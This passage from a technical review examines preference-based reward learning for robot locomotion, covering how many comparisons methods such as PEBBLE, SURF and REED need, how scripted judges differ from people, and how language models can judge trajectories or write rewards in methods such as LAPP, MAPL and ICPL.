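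A reward model that predicts choices more accurately can still produce a worse policy. In tests with imperfect scripted judges, Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. Larger reward models didn't reliably help either. Policies improved steadily with model size only in the feeding task, and only with the largest set of comparisons. Tien and colleagues also compared a larger and a smaller reward model with the true reward using EPIC, a distance measure on which 0 means that two reward functions are equivalent. The larger model was closer to the true reward on the recorded movements (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the movements that the trained policy produced (0.707 against 0.598).

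A better test is to watch the trained robot. Kim and colleagues compared unlabelled runs from policies trained with different reward models, and preferred those from the Preference Transformer. The evaluators were the same people who had answered the training questions, so the result shows that the policy suited their taste, but other viewers might not agree.

### Keeping the policy near what judges have seen

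Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy's movements close to the recorded ones. They trained a second network to tell the two apart, and lowered the reward when the policy's movements looked too different. Performance got worse. The policy found movements that exploited errors in both the reward model and the second network, because the second network had also learned from a fixed set of examples.

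Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, changed how the program fits the reward model instead. They point out that the reward trains the policy and the policy produces the next clips, but the usual fitting step ignores this loop. Their program maximises

(log-probability of the judges' answers) − λ × (total reward predicted for the current policy)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. With λ at 0.01, lowering the policy's predicted total from 200 to 150 improves the objective by 0.5. The program will therefore lower it unless this reduces the log-probability of the answers by more than 0.5. High predicted rewards survive only if the judges' answers support them, which should make the model more cautious about whatever the policy is currently exploiting.

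Chakraborty and colleagues explain the term in the opposite way, as favouring rewards under which the current policy does well, but that would require a plus sign. The minus sign makes more sense as protection against over-optimisation. However, judges' answers don't determine the constant in the rewards, so the program could reduce the penalty by subtracting the same amount from every reward, without changing how the gaits compare. The assumption that rewards are never negative limits how much it can subtract.

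Chakraborty and colleagues tested REBEL on a simulated two-legged walker and a cheetah, with scripted judges that sometimes made mistakes. REBEL learned faster than PEBBLE, with or without SURF's automatic answers, and came closer to the best possible reward. Each curve averages three runs. They measured only the true reward and did not check whether the gap between predicted and true reward had narrowed, so the improvement may have another cause.

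*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) addresses a mismatch that arises even when the policy stays close to the recorded movements. Judges' answers constrain only a clip's total, but reinforcement learning relies on the reward of each step. PAWS uses the step values only as a sum. It trains the policy to imitate recorded clips, weighting each clip by exp(A/λ), where A is the clip's learned total and λ controls how strongly the best clips dominate. With λ at 1, a clip with a total of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 1. Every command in a clip gets the same weight, so the robot also copies a stumble in an otherwise excellent clip, though less often if most good clips don't contain one.

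Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently beat earlier methods on simulated arms and walking robots. A program with access to the true reward or similar expert measures supplied the preferences. The method needs recordings that already contain good movement, because it reweights existing clips instead of searching for new movements. That makes it safer than open-ended reinforcement learning, but less suited to learning a gait that no robot has yet produced.

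Other researchers ask the judges for more information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each choice, such as "avoids collisions", to help the model separate the cause of a preference from features that happen to accompany it. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the usual correlations change, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. A reason such as "it moves faster" could help a walker's reward model learn that the forward lean was incidental.

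### What fresh comparisons can repair

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, and their robots did poorly when all the comparisons were collected at the start. New clips of the leaning robot would show it at 40 degrees, judges would prefer clips of an upright robot, and the next version of the reward model would no longer score the lean higher. Each round of comparisons covers the movements the policy has recently learned.

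After the judges' choices correct the reward model, the policy may move to a different posture that the model overrates, and the judges then have to catch that one too. They can correct an error only if the clips they compare differ in that respect. If every recent clip leans at about 40 degrees, comparing them won't reveal that standing upright is better, so the program needs to pair new clips with older ones.

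Tien and colleagues did include such pairs in a preliminary test. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted the answers very well, and the policy still performed poorly. Recovery may have been harder because they had already trained the reward model and the policy on the original data, whereas the 2017 robots were trained with new answers from early on.

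Collecting new answers from judges helps little if the fault is in the reward model's inputs or in its assumption about how judges choose. A model that receives no information about slipping feet will not gain it from another hundred clips of slipping. If judges choose by regret but the program fits their choices as if they compared summed rewards, it will misread the new answers in the same way as the old ones.

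## How many comparisons are needed, and do scripted judges stand in fairly for people?

A judge has to supply new comparisons throughout a simulated robot's training. In the 2017 experiments, each robot needed about 700, and later researchers looked for ways to use fewer. They nearly always tested their methods with scripted judges, so their results show how many comparisons a program has to make, and a person may have to make more.

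### Exploring first and reusing old movement

A robot with random settings twitches on the floor, and a choice between two clips of twitching teaches the reward model very little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the robot explore for 10,000 time steps before the first question. During this phase, its reward depends only on how unfamiliar its current state is:

exploration reward = ln(distance from the current state to the k-th closest state visited so far)

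If the robot lies still, its sensor readings stay close to many earlier ones. A distance of 0.1 from those readings gives a reward of −2.3, while a new posture at a distance of 2 gives 0.7. The robot therefore learns to move in many different ways, so the first clips the judge sees differ more from one another.

PEBBLE also learns more from each movement. The 2017 robots learned only from fresh trajectories and needed new ones after every update. PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. However, the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model. Suppose an early version gave 0.8 to a step in which the robot slid along on its back, and the judge's later answers lowered this to −0.5. If the old reward stayed in storage, the policy would keep learning to slide. PEBBLE therefore recalculates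 every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, which takes some computing time but no extra answers from the judge.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with standard rewards. Walker-walk and Cheetah-run use bodies that move in a plane, and Quadruped-walk uses a four-legged robot with twelve commands. A scripted judge gave 400, 700 or 1,400 answers, and each result is an average of ten runs. With 1,400 answers, robots trained with PEBBLE performed as well as robots trained with soft actor-critic on the true reward. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, PPO. With up to 2,100 answers, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

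Some of the improvement came from initial exploration alone, which also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on Walker and Quadruped. When the researchers added PEBBLE's two parts one at a time on Quadruped, recalculating old rewards helped significantly, and initial exploration helped further.

### Letting the reward model answer

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added automatic answers to PEBBLE. The program draws pairs of clips that no judge has seen and uses the reward model to predict which clip the judge would prefer. If the model gives one clip a probability above 0.99 (0.999 for Cheetah), the program treats that prediction as an answer and trains the model on it.

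An automatic answer adds no information from the judge. Each one also changes the model very little, because the gradient at each time step is at most 0.01 when the model already gives that answer a probability of 99 per cent. But there are many such answers, and SURF trains on altered versions of the clips, for which the model's confidence may be lower. The model can also be confidently wrong. If it has learned to reward leaning instead of speed, training on its automatic answers will reinforce the mistake.

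SURF crops the clips. It cuts a piece of 45 to 55 steps from each of two 60-step clips and keeps the judge's original answer. The two pieces have the same length, because the formula compares totals, but they may start at different points. A person who preferred one walk to another would usually still prefer it with a few steps missing, unless the crop removed a decisive stumble. In tests on Walker, every amount of cropping improved PEBBLE, although the widest range did slightly worse than the next widest.

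With 100 or 1,000 scripted answers, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on the same three locomotion tasks, over five runs each. On Walker, the advantage was largest with 50 or 100 answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that people needed in 2017, 100 answers would take a person five to eight minutes, and 1,000 would take 50 to 83 minutes. Park and colleagues' estimate of only a few minutes for these numbers of answers is therefore right for 100 but too low for 1,000.

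### What a few hundred answers achieve

Park and colleagues published their locomotion results as curves, but Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) give numbers for PEBBLE, SURF and their own method, REED, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. In REED, part of the reward model also learns to predict what state will follow each command. It can learn this from every movement the robot makes, including the great majority that no judge sees. Commands with similar results then tend to get similar rewards.

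A perfect scripted judge answered the questions, and each score is an average of ten runs. A score of 1 means the robot collected as much true reward over all of training as one that learned directly from the true reward, so a slow start lowers the score even if the final walk is good. The REED column shows one of two versions.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
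| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED does as well with 50 answers as existing methods do with 500. Compared with PEBBLE, this holds for Quadruped, but REED falls somewhat short on Walker and well short on Cheetah. The ranking of the methods also varies by task. With 500 answers, SURF clearly beats PEBBLE on Quadruped but clearly loses to it on Cheetah. The standard deviations between runs range from 0.10 to 0.26, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

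The number of comparisons allowed for robots that learn by new trials has changed little since. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which combines comparisons with prior knowledge of the task, uses 500 for Walker and 1,000 for Quadruped. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows 500 for Walker.

Studies use far fewer answers when the program already has recordings of the robot. Mu and colleagues used 200 answers for Walker and 500 for Cheetah in their main tests of CLARIFY. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from only ten answered pairs and reports better results than earlier methods with equally few answers. A network trained on many ordinary videos turns each clip into a point, so that clips of similar movement lie close together.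 The program then matches unjudged clips to judged ones.

Suppose the judge preferred clip A to clip B. A new clip C matches A with a weight of 0.8 and B with 0.2, and a new clip D does the reverse. The score in favour of C is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the program records that the judge would prefer C to D. It extends the ten answers this way to as many as 10,000 further pairs of clips from the locomotion recordings. So few answers are needed because the video network and the recordings supply the rest of the information. But somebody must already have recorded useful movement, and a robot that starts from nothing has no such recordings.

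### How a scripted judge works

A person needs 25 to 42 minutes to give 500 answers for one robot. Comparing methods takes far longer. Metcalf and colleagues tested six methods on three locomotion tasks with ten runs each, 180 runs in total. At 500 answers per run, people would have to give 90,000 answers, which would take 75 to 125 hours of uninterrupted judging. Answers from one run are of little use in another because each robot moves differently and each method chooses its own pairs to compare.

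Scripted judges dominate the literature mainly because a program can answer all these questions at once. *PrefCLM* (2024) notes that most existing work uses them to make comparing methods easier and more systematic. The usual kind, like the one from 2017, does not tire, detects a difference of a thousandth of a point and always applies the same standard.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this judge unrealistic and built a benchmark with five imperfect ones. Each has a single fault, so that its effect can be measured separately:

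| Judge | How it answers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the larger total | Fairly good performance |
| Noisy | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Often poor performance |
| Mistaken | Picks the larger total, then reverses 10 per cent of its answers | Often poor performance |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Plotted but not discussed |
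| Skipping | Discards a pair if both clips score very low | Better than perfect answers on Quadruped |
| Tie-calling | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Better than perfect answers on Quadruped |

The short-sighted judge multiplies the reward of each step by 0.9 for every step that comes after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65 per cent of the weight. The thresholds for skipping and ties depend on how well the robot currently performs:

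threshold = 0.1 × (steps in the clip / steps in the episode) × (robot's average total per episode)

If a robot averages 600 points over 1,000 steps, a typical 50-step clip scores 30 points and the threshold is 3. The skipping judge discards a pair only if both clips score below 3, and the tie-calling judge calls a tie if their scores differ by less than 3.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method with these judges on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks. They report the sizes of the drops only in charts, which show fairly clearly that wrong answers do more harm than missing ones. Ties and skips may help because a perfect judge has to choose a winner even between two useless clips that barely differ in quality, and the reward model then learns to exaggerate the difference. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

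Skipping pairs can hurt in other settings. Mu and colleagues used a judge that skips pairs too close to distinguish, and they had to provide better recordings for three of their robot-arm tasks because every method would otherwise have failed.

B-Pref also contains a test that offers only weak evidence against the 2017 correction for slips. Lee and colleagues softened each answer, counting the chosen clip as 0.95 instead of 1, and found only marginal gains with the mistaken judge on Walker. The 2017 correction, by Christiano and colleagues, softened the predictions instead. After a slip on a pair whose totals are 10 apart, softened answers still leave a gradient of about 0.95 at each step, while the 2017 correction reduces it to almost nothing.

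Researchers still use imperfect scripted judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds B-Pref-style errors that change 16 or 28 per cent of the answers. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper on REED, reports that the method helps most when answers are few or wrong. Driss and colleagues say they follow B-Pref's tie-calling judge, but their judge picks a winner at random when two clips are close. On average, this trains the reward model in the same direction as a tie would, but with more noise.

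All these judges start from the known reward and add errors to it. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong at random, more answers eventually reveal the right order, but people also make errors that repeat. A thousand more answers about OpenAI's robot hand, from the same camera angle, would probably have contained the same mistake. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) comes closer to this problem by mixing reliable judges with ones that answer randomly or prefer the worse clip. On Walker, more answers helped when reliable judges were the majority, but not when judges with reversed preferences dominated.

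### Does pressing a button take 10,000 comparisons?

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger figure than 500. Citing B-Pref, it states that even learning to press a button takes over 10,000 labelled comparisons. The method it proposes has a budget of 49 comparisons.

Button pressing is one of the robot-arm tasks in B-Pref, and Lee and colleagues ran their arm experiments with budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 answers. They chose these budgets in advance and did not look for the smallest number that works. Metcalf and colleagues later tested PEBBLE on the same task, where it scored 0.37 with 2,500 answers and 0.66 with 10,000, on the scale used in the table above. A robot may well need more than 10,000 answers to match one trained on the true reward throughout, but neither study shows that it must. The locomotion tasks in these studies needed far fewer answers than the arm tasks.

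### When people answered the questions

In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues judged some additional movements themselves by watching one-second clips. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and taught the quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. They did not train a rival preference method with their own answers, so the figures of 50 and 900 come from different teams with different judges, and there is no common measure of how good the flips were.

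Their most useful result with human judges concerns Walker. When trained on the benchmark's reward, the robot reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 answers from people, it learned to walk on both. A scripted judge that adds up the benchmark's reward could not have taught this, because it would have given the one-legged walk the maximum score. Adding noise to the judge's answers does not fix this, because scripted tests measure how well a method recovers a reward somebody has already written, and people are often asked because that reward is wrong.

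Few studies used people to train robots on comparable tasks:

| Study | Judges | Answers per training set | Runs | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Mostly contractors | 700 | 1 | People with a scripted judge |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | The authors | 50 to 200 | Shown in videos | People with the benchmark's reward, on Walker |
| Kim and colleagues | The authors | 100 to 1,000 | 8 | Two reward models, with people and with a scripted judge |
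| Mu and colleagues, CLARIFY | People shown pairs of clips | 100 | 3 | Two ways of choosing pairs |

(Luu and colleagues also compared human with scripted answers on Hopper and Walker, but only for their own method.)

Only Kim and colleagues' experiment can show whether two methods rank the same way with human and scripted judges. On the Hopper and Walker recordings, their Preference Transformer was on average well ahead of the one-step reward model with human answers, but only slightly ahead with scripted ones. A researcher who had used only the scripted judge would have concluded that the choice of reward model didn't matter for these robots. One set of recordings produced most of the difference, so the experiment suggests that scripted judges can mislead but doesn't establish by how much.

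None of these studies compared PEBBLE, SURF and REED using human answers. Scripted tests are good evidence that these methods recover a known reward from fewer error-free answers. They are much weaker evidence about which method would need the fewest answers from a person, especially since the methods' ranking changes from task to task even when the judge is perfect.

The number of answers also doesn't measure how hard they are to give. In B-Pref, rules that chose pairs by uncertainty produced better quadrupeds than random choice did, even though the tie-calling judge called more ties on those pairs. A scripted judge handles a near-tie as quickly as any other pair, while a person may watch it several times and then guess.

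### Comparing a few gait settings

All the methods described so far use people's answers to fit a neural network that scores every time step. Engineers who already have a walking controller can ask people for much less feedback. They describe a gait by a few parameters, such as step length and step duration, and have people compare the gaits that different settings produce. Conventional software turns the settings into planned joint movements, and a controller computes the torques needed to follow them.

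Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues used this approach with Atalante, a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs (*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, 2019). The wearer walks with two settings, says which felt better and can also suggest an improvement. Their algorithm, CoSpar, uses the answers to choose what to try next, and in the experiments it consistently found settings that the wearers preferred. Tucker and colleagues chose comparisons because exoskeleton walking is unfamiliar, and wearers can compare two gaits more easily and reliably than score one.

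The wearer can also feel things that a viewer may not see in a clip, such as a jolt at the hip. But the wearer has to walk with each setting, which takes longer than watching a one-second clip, and the device cannot learn by falling thousands of times with a person inside. Keeping the number of comparisons small therefore matters much more here than in simulation.

The number of possible gaits still grows quickly as engineers add parameters. Six parameters with ten settings each give a million combinations. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one combination would take at least 20 comparisons, even if all were perfectly informative. In practice, algorithms can save some comparisons by assuming that similar settings feel similar. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues,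 2020) made larger searches manageable with LineCoSpar, an algorithm that considers only settings along one line through the space of combinations, collects comparisons there and then moves to another line. In the example above, a line that changes one parameter contains ten combinations instead of a million.

Their human trials found that preferences tended to correlate with objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, but that wearers differed in what they valued. Pooling answers from several people, as the 2017 experiments did, would hide these differences, which are the reason to ask each exoskeleton wearer. Later work, including *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), applies preference learning to the assistance an exoskeleton gives its wearer.

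The same approach works for robots that nobody wears. *POLAR* (2022) describes experiments with AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot, and AMPRO3, a powered artificial leg. Engineers normally adjust the gait generator by hand, guessing how each parameter will affect the real machine. In these experiments, the researchers used people's comparisons to guide the changes instead, and they report stable, efficient and natural walking.

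The people's contribution is also easy to see, because their answers determined only a short list of settings. The engineers supplied the robot model, the gait generator and the controller that keeps the robot upright. Dividing the work this way needs far fewer comparisons, but the robot can only perform movements that the generator allows. People could choose a more comfortable stride, but they could not teach Hopper a backflip unless somebody had first built a generator that produces backflips.

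## Can language models take over part of the judging?

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and write code, may be able to supply some of the knowledge about walking that engineers build into a gait generator. Researchers use language models as judges, which read records of two trajectories and choose the better one. They also use them to write rewards or suggest gaits, and people then judge the resulting movements. A poor suggestion does little harm because a person will reject it, but a model that judges badly trains the robot to move badly, and there may be no person checking.

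### A judge that reads numbers

In *LAPP* (2025), Jian, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare trajectories of a simulated Unitree Go2, a quadruped with twelve joints. For walking on flat ground, the model reads 15 numbers for each of a trajectory's 24 time steps: the commanded speed, the body's velocity in three directions, its three rates of rotation, its height, its three orientation angles, and whether each of the four feet is touching the ground. A pair of trajectories contains 720 numbers, and each request contains five pairs. Jian and colleagues used numbers because they found current models slow, expensive and poor at fine detail when given video.

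The record includes the commanded speed, which an ordinary clip doesn't show. Jian and colleagues describe the input as raw states and actions, but the flat-ground record contains neither torques nor joint targets. On that task, the model gets no more information about motor effort than a person watching a clip.

The request also lists six criteria. The robot should follow the commanded speed, avoid moving sideways or up and down, keep its body about 34 cm high, avoid rotating, stay level, and take long, regular steps. The model decides which of these matter most at the current stage of training, so it can prefer standing to lying down early on and become stricter about the gait later. It may mark two trajectories as tied or as a pair it can't compare, but it is instructed to do so as rarely as possible. Discouraging these answers could be a mistake, because Lee and colleagues' scripted judges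 produced better quadrupeds when the judges were allowed ties or skips.

A transformer then learns a reward from the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula and assuming that 15 per cent of answers are random. For tasks that depend on rhythm, it receives the last eight time steps. The policy trains on

reward = β × (learned reward) + (environment reward)

where the environment reward is a formula that experts wrote by hand. In every task but one, β is 1. Most of these robots would have learned to walk without any comparisons, and the experiments measure what the learned reward adds.

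It made training faster on flat ground, stairs and scattered obstacles, but not on slopes or waves, which every method learned quickly. It also changed how the robot walked. With the environment reward alone, the robot took 2.78 steps per second. With instructions for quick steps it took 4.54, and with instructions for slow steps it took 1.67. This is good evidence that a written request can control a simple feature of a gait. The answers for a full training run cost about three dollars.

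### The backflip

Jian and colleagues set β to 1 except for a backflip, where they set it to 50. The robot rotated the full 360 degrees and landed. With the hand-written reward alone, its maximum rotation averaged 49.0 degrees. With a reward from *Eureka* (2023), a method in which a language model writes the reward formula itself, it reached 52.8 degrees.

Without the weight of 50, the learned reward would have had little influence, because some terms in the hand-written backflip reward are large. Suppose one of those terms varies by 100 points between a good moment and a bad one, while the learned reward varies by 2. The comparisons hardly matter with β at 1, but they count as much as that term with β at 50. A weight of 50 therefore doesn't mean that the comparisons mattered 50 times as much as the formula, and somebody still had to choose it by hand.

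The robot had other help too. It first learned to jump straight up, started some attempts already in the air, and trained with a lighter body than the one used for testing. All three methods had the same help, so the learned reward made the difference between a flip and a failed jump. The experiment doesn't show that comparisons could have taught the flip without the formula and this help.

Two changes to the method each prevented the flip. With a simpler network that scored each time step separately, the robot rotated 57.2 degrees. With a reward model trained on answers from the whole run, instead of only the most recent ones, the robot rotated 39.6 degrees. However, the angle is a poor measure of how the flip looks, and the flip's appearance was the main advantage of using people's choices when OpenAI trained Hopper in 2017.

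### Three questions instead of one

The method in *MAPL*, from June 2026, uses no environment reward at all. Its researchers thought that a single overall judgment asks too much of a language model, because the model has to weigh several qualities against one another. They had GPT-5-mini answer three separate questions about each pair: which robot follows the commanded speed better, which keeps its body steadier, and which moves more smoothly. A network with three outputs learns from the answers, and the program combines the outputs. On flat and wavy ground, the formula is

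score = 1.5 × (speed) + 1.0 × (stability) + 0.1 × (smoothness)

On stairs and obstacles, the weight on smoothness rises to 0.25.

The reward for each step is the change in this score since the previous step. If σ_t is the score at step t, the discounted total over a long run is

(σ_1 − σ_0) + γ(σ_2 − σ_1) + γ²(σ_3 − σ_2) + … = (1 − γ)(σ_1 + γσ_2 + γ²σ_3 + …) − σ_0

The right-hand side contains the discounted sum of the scores, so rewarding changes in score favours the same policies as rewarding the scores themselves. Using changes also cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. If a fall ends the run, the total is the same as if the robot had kept its last score forever, so the robot can't gain by falling just because ordinary steps score below zero. In the experiments, robots rewarded directly for the score performed substantially worse on all four terrains.

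The researchers trained a simulated Go2 on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, with 500 pairs of trajectories and five runs per method. The robots followed speed commands about as well as robots trained on a ten-term expert reward, and better on some terrains. All three criteria were necessary. The robot hardly learned to move when trained on the speed criterion alone, presumably because nothing rewarded it for staying upright. It scored nearly twice as high with all three criteria as with the best two.

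*MAPL* reports poor results for LAPP, but it tested LAPP without the environment reward that LAPP was designed to use. The results therefore don't show how MAPL compares with LAPP as Jian and colleagues built it.

### Agreement with an expert's formula

To test the judgments themselves, the *MAPL* researchers compared the model's choices on 100 pairs with those of the expert reward:

| Way of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
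|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt, one overall question | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, each asked several times (MAPL) | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The percentages measure different tasks, because the overall choices had to match the full expert reward, while each separate choice only had to match the relevant part of it. An overall choice is harder to match because it depends on the expert's weights. A language model that doesn't know them can read every number correctly and still give the "wrong" answer. Suppose robot A earns 0.10 more than robot B for following the speed command, but its body moves up and down at 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.1. If the expert reward subtracts twice the square of that vertical speed, A loses 0.16 more than B, so B is better. If it subtracts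 the square only once, A loses only 0.08 more, so A is better.

With only 100 pairs, the difference between 63 and 68 per cent could easily be chance, but the rise from 67 to 88 per cent for speed is too large for that. The two methods differ in whether they use separate prompts and whether they repeat the questions. The separate prompts probably matter more, because robots trained on a single answer to each question performed nearly as well as those trained on several.

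The figures also cast doubt on LAPP's assumption about errors. If 15 per cent of answers were random and the rest correct, 92.5 per cent would be right. For accuracy to fall to 68 per cent, 64 per cent of answers would have to be random. Some disagreements will be near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for, and LAPP's prompt includes criteria that the expert reward weighs differently. Still, many of the errors are probably not random, since a model may consistently give too much weight to body height, for example.

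None of these percentages measures agreement with people. A person who dislikes a stiff gait might disagree with both the language model and the expert's formula.

### What the numbers reveal

A model reading numbers has its clearest advantage over a person watching a clip when judging smoothness. *MAPL* prompts the model to prefer smaller changes between consecutive commands. Suppose one robot holds a joint target at 0.51 radians while another alternates between 0.50 and 0.52. The two may look identical on video, but the numbers show the second robot's target changing by 0.02 radians at every step.

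However, the record has to contain those changes. In *MAPL*, the model receives only an evenly spaced sample of the time steps. If it received every second step, the alternating target would be 0.50 throughout, and the robot would seem perfectly smooth. The 98 per cent accuracy suggests that the samples contained enough of the information in these tests.

A program can also easily measure a change between commands without a language model, by subtracting one command from the next, and the expert reward already includes a term that does this. The model is therefore least needed for the criterion it judges most reliably. It is more useful for a request such as "a natural trot", which is easy to write but harder to turn into a formula. We can't use an expert reward to measure how often the model is right about such requests.

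People still have to decide what the model should look for. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the variables by hand, since too many make the request expensive and confusing, and too few leave out something the model needs. The *MAPL* researchers chose three criteria and set their weights. They say their method completely eliminates reward engineering for individual tasks, but they used different smoothness weights on different terrains. The weights seem fairly easy to set, since several large values for speed and stability worked about equally well, though large values for smoothness gave poor results. Choosing three weights is less work than designing a ten-term formula, but the weights still determine how much speed the robot should give up for a steadier body, and the researchers set them without using comparisons.

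### Letting the model write the reward

In Eureka, the language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward programs. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each program, and a separate task score identifies the best one. The model then receives that program, with data on how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes an improved set. The tests used five rounds of 16 programs each. *Eureka* reports that the resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one standard set and on 15 of 20 in another. Some of the best rewards had little correlation with the human-written ones.

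The method still needs a task score, so it can't be used directly when nobody can write one. In ICPL, Yu and colleagues replace the score with a person's choices. The language model writes six reward programs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy with each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model then gets the reward programs for those two policies, along with training figures and a summary of how the best programs have changed, and writes six more.

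Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons. Choosing the overall winner from the five best videos takes another four, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL with a scripted judge that used a known task score. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score for ANYmal, which must follow speed commands, is close to zero.

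| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | −1.336 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | −0.730 |
| Language model without feedback | None, except to pick the best result | 9.35 | 8.31 | −0.016 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | −0.007 |
| Eureka, with six programs per round | Uses the task score | 10.86 | 9.06 | −0.003 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than methods such as PEBBLE. But without any feedback, the language model did better on all three robots than PEBBLE did with 15,000 comparisons, by writing 30 reward programs and keeping the best. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the model's prior knowledge of rewards and its access to the source code, neither of which PEBBLE had. The scripted choices helped further on Ant, but the gain on Humanoid is small compared with the variation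 between experiments.

Yu and colleagues' scoring method also favours ICPL. Each score is the highest result from five experiments, and in every ICPL experiment there were 30 policies to choose from. They acknowledge this and report that ICPL also beats the older methods on average scores.

### Human choices and a human-like jump

Five volunteers with no experience of the tasks then replaced the scripted judge. With their feedback, the scores were 11.14 on Ant and 8.39 on Humanoid, compared with 9.35 and 8.31 for the language model without feedback. So people's choices seem to have helped with Ant and made almost no difference for Humanoid. Some of the gain on Ant could come from a newer model, because the human trials used GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback are the same ones reported for the scripted tests, which used an older version of GPT-4.

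Yu and colleagues left ANYmal out of the human trials because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was following its speed commands. A language model given both the commanded and the actual speed has the advantage over people on that task.

The opposite is true of the task they added, making a humanoid jump like a real person. They had no score for it. The simulated robot usually got off the ground the easy way, by lifting one leg, pushing off with the other and then lowering the first. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the floor. The one-legged jump would have scored better on height. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

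Twenty other volunteers compared ICPL's final jump with one produced without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. A volunteer had picked the competing jump from the results of five experiments with 36 reward programs each. But all twenty seem to have compared the same two videos, so the vote is better evidence about those two jumps than about how reliably ICPL produces a good one.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same result, 17 out of 20, in nearly the same words, but says the competing jump came from the reward program that GPT-4o chose as the best of 30. If that were right, the vote would directly compare a human judge with a language model. Because the two descriptions conflict, it is safer to treat the vote only as evidence that human guidance helped.

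ICPL also shifts much of the work from people to computers. Each round trains six new policies, so the participant waits several hours for the next set of videos. An entire experiment takes less than a day on one graphics card.

### Suggesting gaits for people to rank

There is no wait if the robot can already walk in many ways. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, trained one policy to follow five settings that control the robot's speed, body pitch and gait (trotting, pacing or bounding). A user asks for a movement that looks "happy" or "scared", and GPT-4 suggests several combinations of settings. The robot performs them, the user ranks them, and a program uses the ranking to estimate the settings the user wanted.

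Ranking four gaits gives six pairwise comparisons. To get more training data, the program cuts each trajectory into short, overlapping pieces and assumes that every piece of a preferred gait beats every piece of a less preferred one. With 100 steps per trajectory and 20 steps per piece, the six comparisons become about 38,000. The added comparisons contain no new information from the user, and a gait with one awkward moment could mislead the program.

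In simulation, a program ranked the suggestions using an expert's settings for five emotions. The combined method had an average squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the suggestions were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the settings without ranking. Eleven people then watched the movements and preferred the combined method about 76 per cent of the time.

Another version had GPT-4 rank its own suggestions, and people rated it lowest of the four methods, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for the combined method. So the model was good at suggesting gaits but poor at choosing between them. However, it ranked combinations of settings, so the result doesn't show how well it can judge movement. The rankings that did better also came from a program that had access to the expert's answer.

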